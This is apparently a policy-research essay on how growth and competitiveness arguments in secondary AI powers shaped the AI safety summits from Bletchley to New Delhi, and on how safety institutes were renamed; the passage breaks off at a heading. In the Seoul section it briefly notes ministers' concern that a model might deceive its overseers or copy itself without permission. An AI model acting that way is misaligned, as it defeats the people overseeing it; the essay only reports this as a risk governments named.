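# How competitiveness arguments in secondary AI powers affected international AI safety diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

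## The countries, the summits and the question

Since 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence, each of which has produced a joint declaration. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, dealt mainly with severe harm from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Most of the declaration from the fourth, held in New Delhi in February 2026, concerned access, adoption and growth. Over the same period, several of the government institutes that test advanced models dropped the word "safety" from their names. Safety diplomacy, meaning talks, declarations and joint technical work aimed at preventing serious harm from AI, plainly weakened.

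All four host countries trail the United States and China in AI, and their governments were also arguing at home that AI policy should bring growth and investment. Those arguments may explain the shift, but several other things that happened in the same period could also explain it.

### The countries behind the leaders

A secondary AI power is a country or bloc with real AI capacity that trails the United States and China. Examples are Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the European Union. Most writers, including Winter-Levy in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), use the term "middle power", but they draw the boundary in different places. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) sorts countries by capability into two superpowers, then countries such as Britain, France and South Korea that are strong in research and deployment but lack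 some of the inputs for frontier models, then "follower states". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also considers ambition, defining middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but still want to influence how the world develops, uses and governs AI. That definition includes Saudi Arabia, whose plans rest on capital, a state-owned company and deals with the United States, and it also fits the kind of government that would offer to host a summit.

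The gap in computing power is wide. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say over the technology. The estimates he relies on, reported in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), come from the research group Epoch AI. About 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide from 2022 to mid-2026 went to the United States and 10% to China, which left 18% for everyone else. Carnegie Endowment (2026) researchers write that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

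Private investment is even more concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025. Britain received $5.9 billion, France $4.4 billion, Canada $4.3 billion, India $4.1 billion, Germany $3.9 billion, Singapore and South Korea $1.8 billion each, and Japan $1.1 billion. Together, these eight countries received about $27 billion, less than a tenth of the American total. That is more than twice China's $12.4 billion, but the comparison is misleading because the data exclude state money, and Chinese government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. The gap with the United States is also growing, as American investment rose 160% in a year while European investment rose 7%.

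Few leading models come from outside the United States and China. Epoch AI keeps a list of "notable" models, chosen for technical advance, historical importance or citations. From that list, Stanford HAI counts 50 American models for 2025, 30 Chinese, five South Korean, and one each from Canada, France and Britain. Notable models are not always frontier models, so if anything these counts overstate how many leading models the smaller countries produce. The counts change as Epoch AI adds models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a later tally for 2025, by South Korea's science ministry, of 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models.

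Still, these countries have considerable strengths. Brookings points out that European, Japanese and South Korean firms supply chip-making machines, memory and materials on which the American technology industry depends. Britain had 172 newly funded AI companies in 2025 to China's 161. According to Stanford HAI, generative AI has reached 61% of people in Singapore but only 28% in the United States. A minister in London or Singapore can therefore tell voters, with some justification, both that the country is falling behind and that it has something to win. Competitiveness rhetoric needs both claims, because a country with no chance would have no reason to reorganise its policy around the race.

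### Declarations and institutes

A summit declaration states shared intent. The host government leads the drafting and other governments negotiate the wording, but the result is not a treaty, so no parliament ratifies it and no court enforces it. The New Delhi text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) describes one initiative after another as "voluntary", and often as "non-binding" too. Officials do much of the work before any leader arrives. EU member states approved the Paris statement by a written vote that closed on the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. The notice of that vote, Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), classifies the text as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. A year later, EU delegations received a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration that left the number of countries blank (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit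 Declaration*, 2026). The final version came out late on a Saturday, a day after most people expected it (Fortune, 2026).

The series so far:

| Date | Host | Official title | Endorsers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU |
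| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | 57 countries on the first published list, with the European Commission and 14 other organisations |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | Planned |

News reports often give other totals, usually for mundane reasons. The Seoul summit produced two texts with different signatories, both of which appear in Australia's Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The French presidency's first list for Paris, attached to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 58 numbered country entries, but Estonia appears twice. The list also includes research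 institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. The presidency said the same day that more countries might sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). New Delhi's total rose from 88 on 21 February to 91 a few days later, when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Indian ministry's list now has 92 names.

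The summits' names have also changed. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, the signatories looked forward to "future international AI Safety Summits". No later host has used that name. The Swiss have chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Hosts clearly have a lot of say in how their summits are presented. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* claims that each summit reflected the character of its host, but that is probably too simple, since a host still has to find words that other governments will accept.

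The diplomacy also involves safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, whatever their current names. The leaders in Seoul listed three tasks for them: research, testing and guidance. A statement by the leaders' ministers the next day outlines the testing. Officials and scientists decide which capabilities could cause severe harm, such as helping a non-state group make biological weapons or evading human oversight. They measure how far a model has those capabilities without added safeguards, and they try to agree on a threshold beyond which the risk would be severe unless the developer acted to reduce it. None of the three tasks includes the power to stop a company from releasing a model, so an institute has influence only if companies give it access and ministers or developers act on what it finds.

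The Seoul leaders also wanted the institutes to work together. The institutes launched a joint network in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The change is hard to interpret, partly because the new name describes much of what the members did under the old one. The same people and tools can check whether a model would help a terrorist and whether it is reliable enough to sell to a hospital.

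### Growth and control

Governments that want to catch up in AI appeal to competitiveness and sovereignty, and mix the two freely in speeches. Competitiveness concerns growth and market share, including how much investment a country attracts, how quickly its firms adopt AI and where it stands in the race. AI sovereignty concerns control, meaning a country's ability to use and steer AI without depending on decisions made in another country. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, made the sovereignty argument when he told the Paris summit that AI raised "a question of sovereignty and strategic self-determination".

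Chatham House defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, and treats economic competitiveness as one of the reasons for wanting it, alongside national security. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a study of data-centre building in poorer countries, describes a range of sovereignty from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign suppliers. It adopts a scheme that divides sovereignty into data, computing power, models and norms, and a country can be strong in one and weak in the others. No country is fully independent in all four, and Chatham House judges that even the United States and China could not supply themselves with everything.

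Competitiveness and sovereignty often call for different policies. In late 2025 Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. This clearly helps Indian competitiveness but does much less for sovereignty, because an American company would run the machines. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan promised sovereign infrastructure, but its headline result was foreign investment, which serves competitiveness rather than sovereignty. Chatham House reports that the plan drew commitments of more than £14 billion.

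Brookings advises middle powers to avoid competing on scale or price, where they would lose, and instead to use public purchasing in hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where the supplier's legal jurisdiction matters more than cost. It also wants them to be able to move their work between providers. A finance ministry interested only in growth would find much of this expensive, and it would give countries only partial control. For example, Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to run on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so it remains exposed to American export rules.

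The distinction matters for safety policy because a government that judges everything by growth will see a test or rule that rival countries do not impose as a cost, and will want to lighten it or wait until others adopt it too. A government that cares about control has a reason to keep testers, since somebody at home has to be able to examine a foreign model before a hospital or a ministry comes to depend on it. That work is close to what a safety institute does. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* classifies safety protocols under norms.

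Concern for sovereignty can still hinder safety diplomacy. Governments protective of their own control may dislike international rules of any kind, and the New Delhi signatories promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". But a speech about sovereignty is not, by itself, evidence that a government wanted less attention to severe harm. Grouping sovereignty and competitiveness arguments together as "industrial policy" would overstate how often governments argued from competitiveness.

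### What would count as a cause

Industrial policy is state action to build up chosen industries, for example through subsidies, public computing power, procurement or lighter rules. The question is whether industrial-policy arguments in the secondary AI powers helped shift the focus of the summits and institutes from severe harm to investment, adoption and national capacity, or only accompanied a shift that had other causes. The arguments helped if, without them, the agenda would have kept more of its safety content or lost it later.

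Competitiveness arguments could have affected diplomacy without being correct or being the only cause. A government that believes safety rules drive investors away will behave much the same whether or not the belief is true. Whether safety makes a country less competitive is therefore a separate question, with its own evidence.

Britain, a secondary AI power, created the safety agenda in 2023, when it trailed the United States just as it did in 2025. The Bletchley declaration itself recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Being behind and wanting to compete therefore cannot alone explain why the agenda later changed. If competitiveness arguments caused the change, they must have grown stronger, spread to the officials who write summit texts, or met less resistance than before. Other explanations are also possible. Washington might have changed its policy and taken others with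 it. The guest list also grew from 28 countries to 90, and many of the newcomers are developing countries with good reasons of their own to put access ahead of frontier risk.

Four kinds of evidence can help to separate these possibilities, though none of them settles the matter alone.

Evidence about timing is the easiest to collect. A government's growth argument could have contributed to a change in the summit agenda only if the government was making it before the agenda changed. Even then, a third event may have caused both, so timing is better for ruling out a cause than for establishing one.

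Tracing who proposed phrases about investment or adoption, and who proposed cutting phrases about catastrophic harm, gives more direct evidence of how competitiveness arguments affected summit texts. Where drafts have leaked or a government has published its position, a reader can compare versions and see whose wording survived. But most drafts circulate in confidence, so the record has large gaps, and the host will have influenced nearly all of the wording.

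A refusal to sign is more informative than a signature. Signing a voluntary text has almost no consequences for a government, which is how the United States, China, Russia and Iran could all be on the New Delhi list. A government that declines to sign loses some goodwill and usually has to give a reason. That reason may be an excuse, so it needs checking against what the same government was asking for at home.

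How the institutes act after being renamed takes longer to observe, but it is the hardest evidence to fake. A new name costs little, and ministers may choose it to please a domestic or American audience, whereas budgets, staff and the choice of tests cost real money. If a renamed institute keeps examining models for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, the change was mostly in name. If its scientists move to certifying products for exporters, the competitiveness argument has affected its work, and one can then ask who pressed for the change.

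## 2023 and 2024: the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul

The British government was using AI safety to court investors several months before the Bletchley Park summit. In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak opened London Tech Week and told the industry that he wanted Britain to be the best country in the world to start, grow and invest in technology businesses (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He also promised to host a summit and said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. He treated the two aims as one, saying that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".

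A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that becoming a leader in safe AI would attract more of the technology's jobs and investment to Britain. He ranked the country third in the world for tech, behind the United States and China, and said the government would not "rush to regulate" but would test models itself. It had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute. The government was spending much more on computing, with nearly £1 billion going to a supercomputer and £2.5 billion to quantum computers.

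Testing suited a government that wanted both safety and investment, because an institute could examine models without imposing legal requirements on the companies Britain hoped to attract. In remarks the UK government published, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that the first country to tackle the main safety risks would also be the first to benefit fully from AI.

In 2023, competitiveness rhetoric worked in favour of safety diplomacy. It is hard to say how much it mattered, because Sunak also cited an assessment by the intelligence services and a warning from hundreds of AI experts about human extinction, and he had domestic political reasons to want a successful summit. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged it a success in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*. Still, a government that backs safety partly to attract investment has less reason to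 continue if it comes to believe that investors are indifferent to safety or dislike it.

### How Britain got the United States and China to sign

Inviting China was controversial within Sunak's party. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to him urging him to reconsider and to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the invitation by saying that China was one of the leading nations in AI, James and Young reported for Reuters. Sunak argued that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

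Britain handled the problem by, in effect, holding two meetings. On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The next day a smaller group met the heads of AI companies and agreed a separate plan for testing models. Sunak called this group "like-minded governments" in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China's science ministry said its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had also attended on the second day. According to The Japan Times (2023), Britain had left China off its list of participants and out of the group photograph, and declined to explain why.

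The declaration required little of either power. In the text that the UK government published, the signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own national policies, which they accepted might differ. The United States also got something it could present as its own initiative. Vice President Kamala Harris attended, the US and UK governments each announced a safety institute, and they signed bilateral agreements on AI safety, which *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) counts among the summit's important developments.

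The declaration contains little about shared testing, although people often remember Bletchley for it. The 28 countries encouraged developers to test their systems and listed evaluation metrics and testing tools among the things governments could work on at home. The shared plan is in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day that covers ten countries, the EU and ten companies. The governments planned to build public testing capacity, work towards common methods, and see that outside testers examined models before and after release. They also planned to share results, when safe, with other countries where a company would deploy the model. Cuéllar, who took part as president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023) that China, Brazil, India and Indonesia also signed the testing commitment,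 but the official list includes none of them.

The promise to share results was probably the most valuable part of the statement for a country like Canada or Singapore. Under the statement, each government oversees the testing of models developed on its territory. Most of the leading models came from American companies, so the smaller members would depend heavily on what American testers chose to tell them. In late April 2024, Politico reported that even the British institute was still waiting for access to models before release from three of the four developers that had promised it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

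Some participants had wanted much more. Several suggested that governments would eventually have to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Participants also proposed presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, which would create a "gate" before release, and letting governments test models early in training. They agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France.

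### The complaint that the summit was too narrow

Before the Bletchley summit began, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter to Sunak calling it a "missed opportunity" that marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International and the main American union federation. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* summarises their argument that ministers were focusing on remote dangers while algorithms were already being used to fire people and unfairly profile loan applicants. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* quotes the letter at greater length, including its objection that the companies behind frontier AI would help shape the rules at a closed meeting.

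The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that defining safety mainly by extreme risks would leave every existing AI system outside international governance. Its associate director, Andrew Strait, had already called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), explains why the organisers concentrated on misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They did not deny that bias, misinformation and mass automation were serious problems, but thought that national governments and existing forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were better placed to deal with them. They wanted around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused, though about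 150 came. For everyone else they arranged workshops with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy, and they later told the UK Parliament that they had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations.

The argument about scope seems reasonable, given how many other forums there were. CSIS, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, credited Britain with defining the subject precisely and called the summit a substantive contribution. The reply on attendance is weaker, since a workshop two weeks before the summit gave unions no say over what ministers discussed. The delegates also disagreed about scope. Cuéllar recalls that some wanted more attention to bias, disinformation and jobs, while others wanted to make sure poorer countries benefited from the technology.

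These critics mostly cared about rights, working conditions and fairness between countries, not about any nation's place in the AI race. So by the end of 2023, many people already wanted a broader agenda for reasons unrelated to industrial policy. Any host who moved the summits away from frontier risk could expect some of them to approve.

### Seoul puts innovation and inclusivity beside safety

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, opened the leaders' online session by proposing safety, innovation and inclusiveness as three values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The leaders adopted all three as "interrelated goals" in the Seoul Declaration, and their ministers organised their statement the next day under the same three headings. Korean newspapers treated the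 addition of innovation and inclusiveness as the host's achievement. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* ranked the consensus on these two as the most important result, and The Korea Times (2024) described both as new goals.

Innovation and inclusivity had already come up at Bletchley, where the governments endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation and help for developing countries, and Britain, Canada, the United States and others announced an £80 million programme to support AI in Africa. But the Bletchley signatories kept these themes in the surrounding paragraphs of their declaration and devoted its list of future work to frontier risk. In Seoul, the ministers gave innovation and inclusivity their own headings in their statement, with seven numbered paragraphs between them, compared with six for safety.

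Parts of the innovation section closely match South Korean industrial interests. In the text published by Australia's Department of Industry, the ministers said they would support AI adoption in manufacturing, logistics and finance, and give start-ups and small firms easier access to AI resources. They described investment, research and workforce training as government priorities, and encouraged the use of low-power AI chips. South Korea has a large manufacturing sector and an important chip industry. Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, promised at the summit that his company would work towards safe, innovative and inclusive AI.

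That may reflect South Korea's industrial aims, but the published texts don't show who proposed which clause, and nearly every government at the summit wanted growth. Yoon also had another reason for proposing the three values. His government was already promoting a "New Digital Order", a set of proposed norms for digital technology, which participants had discussed at Bletchley. Inclusivity does little to help Samsung, but it addresses complaints that poorer countries and campaigners had made in 2023. South Korea's industrial aims may well account for some of the innovation section, but they probably explain much less of the rest.

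Safety stayed on the agenda alongside the new themes. The leaders named no specific harm in their declaration, and the word "catastrophic" appears in neither Seoul text, but the ministers were more specific about danger than the Bletchley signatories had been. They described ways a model might escape human control, including deceiving its overseers and copying itself without permission, and they agreed to have proposals for thresholds of severe risk ready before the Paris summit. They did not take up the idea of requiring models to pass a check before release, or promise to put voluntary commitments into law. The competitiveness language took up space in the texts and ministers' time, but there is little sign that it weakened anything governments had already agreed.

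The larger loss at Seoul was China, which signed neither text. It did send officials and company representatives, and the UK government (2024) stressed that they had taken part in person. Brazil and Ireland, which had also signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement either, while Mexico and New Zealand joined it. The leaders' declaration came from the same ten countries and the EU that had taken part in the Bletchley testing statement. From then on, the governments with the most detailed plans for joint safety work were a fairly small group of American partners, which made the work vulnerable to a change of policy in Washington.

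### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

Companies made the most demanding promises. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 of them agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how they would manage severe risks. Each company would set its own threshold for intolerable risk, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", test how close its models were to that threshold, and set out in advance what it would do if a model reached it. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments are explicitly voluntary, and companies can change their approach if they publicly explain why, according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the commitments but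 said that regulation would have to accompany them, in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

The signatories included companies from South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, as well as from the United States and China. Four more, Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). By December 2025 only 12 of the 20 had published a policy for frontier AI, as the model-testing organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The record differs a good deal by country:

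| Home of the company | Signed | Published a frontier policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Other countries | 6 | 3 (Cohere, G42 and Naver) |

The companies in the last row that had not published a safety policy were Mistral AI of France, the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute and Samsung, though METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Samsung has a framework for AI that runs on its devices. This is weak evidence that firms trying to catch up took safety less seriously, because six companies is a very small sample and a company that is not close to the frontier has less to write about. Some of the published policies also fall short of the promise, since METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine of the 12 and conditions for stopping development in eight.

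The governments committed to much less. In a Statement of Intent on safety science annexed to the Seoul Declaration, the leaders affirmed the importance of cooperation, which they said "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building tests. They also expressed a "shared ambition" to create an international network. A signatory could do none of this without breaking a commitment, but the statement gave the new institutes political backing to start working together.

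### The Network and the science report

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China was not a member. The membership was almost the same as the Seoul leaders' group, but with Kenya added and no separate seats for Germany or Italy.

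In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. They took on the three tasks that the leaders had listed in Seoul, with joint testing as a possibility, and added inclusion, meaning sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development. They gave less attention to innovation, Yoon's other theme, though they hoped cooperation would "drive responsible innovation". A competitiveness agenda is hard to find in the statement, because the members did not mention investment, exports or market share.

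The Network's members wrote of "potential global risks", never of catastrophic or severe harm, and qualified most of their plans with "as appropriate" or "in line with our mandates". A government could therefore give its institute quite different work without leaving the Network or contradicting its mission.

The scientific assessment that began at Bletchley was better protected, because governments nominated advisers but did not control the text. Sunak had proposed a global expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and all the countries at the summit welcomed the idea. Britain's science and technology department then commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser for the second edition, while the experts who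 wrote it had full discretion over the content.

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was published in January 2025, following an interim version released in time for the Seoul summit. It concluded that the future of general-purpose AI was "remarkably uncertain". Its contributors disagreed about the technology's worst dangers. Some expected these to be decades away, while others thought severe threats to public safety could arrive within a few years. They agreed that researchers could not yet explain, in terms people can understand, how these systems reach their outputs.

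By the second edition, in February 2026, capabilities had improved rapidly, especially in mathematics, coding and working autonomously, according to the official release from PR Newswire (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that some emerging risks were already causing documented harm, while others remained uncertain but could be severe. It called the problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting early could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for proof could leave people exposed to serious harm. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) highlighted the conclusion that safety practices were not keeping up with the technology.

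A government that preferred to concentrate on growth could cite the experts' disagreement, or the side of the dilemma about the risk of acting too early. But it could not claim that the scientists had found the danger to be smaller than the Bletchley signatories feared. Reassurance from the report that governments had commissioned to inform the summits therefore does not explain why the summits shifted their focus away from severe harm after 2024.

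## Late 2023 to January 2025: industrial policy in Europe before the Paris summit

In November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, should not include binding rules for the most capable models. All three governments had joined the summit's testing plan, and negotiations over the Act were in their last weeks.

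The European Commission had designed the Act in 2021 around uses of AI, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants, for example. That left a gap, because a single general model can serve thousands of uses that its developer never chose. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed to fill the gap with duties on developers of foundation models, the large general models that other firms adapt to particular tasks, but the three governments objected.

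### Codes of conduct instead of law

Euractiv (2023) saw the paper and reported that the governments wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) quotes them as preferring "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" to "untested norms". Each developer would write a model card, a document describing a model's workings, capabilities and limits. A governance body could help draft the guidelines and check the cards, and the governments left open the possibility of sanctions later. Although they called the self-regulation mandatory, the code would bind only the companies that signed up to it, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains.

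According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the governments' main argument was that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. This is a good description of a hiring tool, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, but a much poorer one of the dangers the same governments had just recognised at Bletchley. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger exists before any company builds an application on it. Still, their position was not strictly inconsistent, because both the Bletchley plans and the code they now proposed were voluntary.

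Two start-ups developing foundation models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had a large part in this. Both pressed their governments for lighter rules. Mistral was unusually well connected through Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, who was now an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million that same month, with Bosch and SAP among the investors. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) recounts that opponents of the draft argued it could be lethal for Mistral and other promising European companies. Italy had no start-up of that standing, so lobbying by national champions probably does not fully explain the governments' paper.

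AI experts quickly responded with a letter on 28 November, warning the German government that an Act without rules for foundation models would be remembered as a historic failure.

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 that kept binding rules. Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

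The three governments won some concessions. Developers can use a code of practice to show compliance. Those who release their models openly are exempt from some of the duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which suited Mistral. France pushed for changes until the last minute before voting in favour, according to Neuillé. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* describes the result as enforceable rules backed by penalties, with codes of conduct still encouraged.

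Two days after the deal, and less than six weeks after his government had signed the Bletchley Declaration, Macron complained in Toulouse that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. The competitiveness argument was therefore already strong in Paris in 2023, but it concerned European law, and there is little sign that France used it against the summits.

The case for protecting a European champion became harder to make in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament felt that France had misled them. The deal probably made Mistral more competitive, but it did little to make Europe less dependent on American firms.

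### France's AI Commission

France had been treating AI as an economic project for some time. Its court of auditors, the Cour des comptes (2025), divides the national AI strategy into phases. The first, from 2018 to 2022, concentrated on research. The second, announced in late 2021 and mostly carried out from 2023, aimed mainly to spread AI through the economy.

In September 2023, French prime minister Élisabeth Borne created an Artificial Intelligence Commission to help put the country at the forefront of the technology. Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion led the commission. They delivered their report, which made 25 proposals, to Macron on 13 March 2024, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*.

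The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024) has a chapter on "the worrying weakness of France and Europe". The commission recommended public investment of €5 billion a year for five years to pay for technology, spread AI through businesses and public services, and train the population. It also proposed a €10 billion fund to finance AI companies and help the rest of French industry adopt AI. That was far more than Sunak's government had set aside for its supercomputer and safety taskforce.

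The Commission proposed a World AI Organisation to evaluate and oversee AI systems, an international fund for AI in the public interest, and a "1% AI" scheme to help developing countries, according to the summary in Dr. AI's *France AI ambition*. These proposals are closer to the themes of the later summits than to those of Bletchley. If other countries had supported it, the World AI Organisation would have been a stronger institution than any that governments agreed to in 2023 or 2024.

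The report matters here mainly because Bouverot, who had just spent six months working out how France could catch up, became Macron's special envoy for the summit and was now organising the world's main meeting on AI safety. Her appointment connected industrial policy to the summit agenda much more directly than a general change of mood in Europe would have. But this depended on France getting the chair. The French view of AI was largely in place before Bletchley, and it gained influence over the summit series when Paris became the next host.

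### When France named the Action Summit

South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the official title of its May 2024 summit. France went further and replaced the word with "action."

The new name was in use by 26 July 2024, when Axios published *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024), an exclusive about Bouverot with the name in its web address. Two days earlier, in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, Pouget (2024) was already treating the summit as an opportunity for France to offer an alternative to the British story about risk, although he thought Paris still had to work out what that alternative was. The French parliamentarians Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) used the French name, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA*, in *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle*, a report registered on 28 and 29 November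 that included five recommendations for the summit.

France had dropped "safety" from the summit's name by July 2024, at least three months before Donald Trump won the election of 5 November and while the Biden administration was still running its own safety institute. Pressure from the Trump administration, which took office on 20 January 2025, therefore cannot explain the name. The choice fits what Macron had been saying since December 2023. French officials might instead have been anticipating a Trump victory, since the Republican platform adopted in July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, but that explanation seems strained.

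Bouverot later gave two reasons for the choice in a podcast interview that Neuillé quotes. She thought that the word "safety" tends to make people focus on risks, which keeps them from being "on the front foot". And after two summits, the organisers wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet". Her use of "we wanted" indicates that the French organisers made the decision, but it doesn't show whether it was her or Macron.

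Her first reason is close to a competitiveness argument, because someone who worries about danger may hesitate to build or invest. Her second is about diplomacy, and a host who cared only about safety could have given it too. The Seoul summit had produced many promises, and it was reasonable to ask for action on them. Even the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, thanked Macron in November 2024 for emphasising action. She gave her account after the decision, so it may be tidier than the original discussion.

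The organisers of the Paris summit chose five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, so it had gone from the subject of a whole summit to part of one theme in five. Only one of the other four themes was clearly about innovation. After the summit, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interpreted "action" as AI adoption, which is a plausible reading of how the event turned out but narrower than what the organisers had planned.

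Sovereignty was also prominent. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI systems that "preserve our sovereignty", while the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* stressed sustainability and the public interest. France had not given up on severe risks either, having issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that covered AI safety. The French evidence therefore suggests that a government that wanted to compete moved safety away from the centre of the summit before American policy changed, and that growth was one of several priorities that replaced it.

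### Draghi's case against the rules

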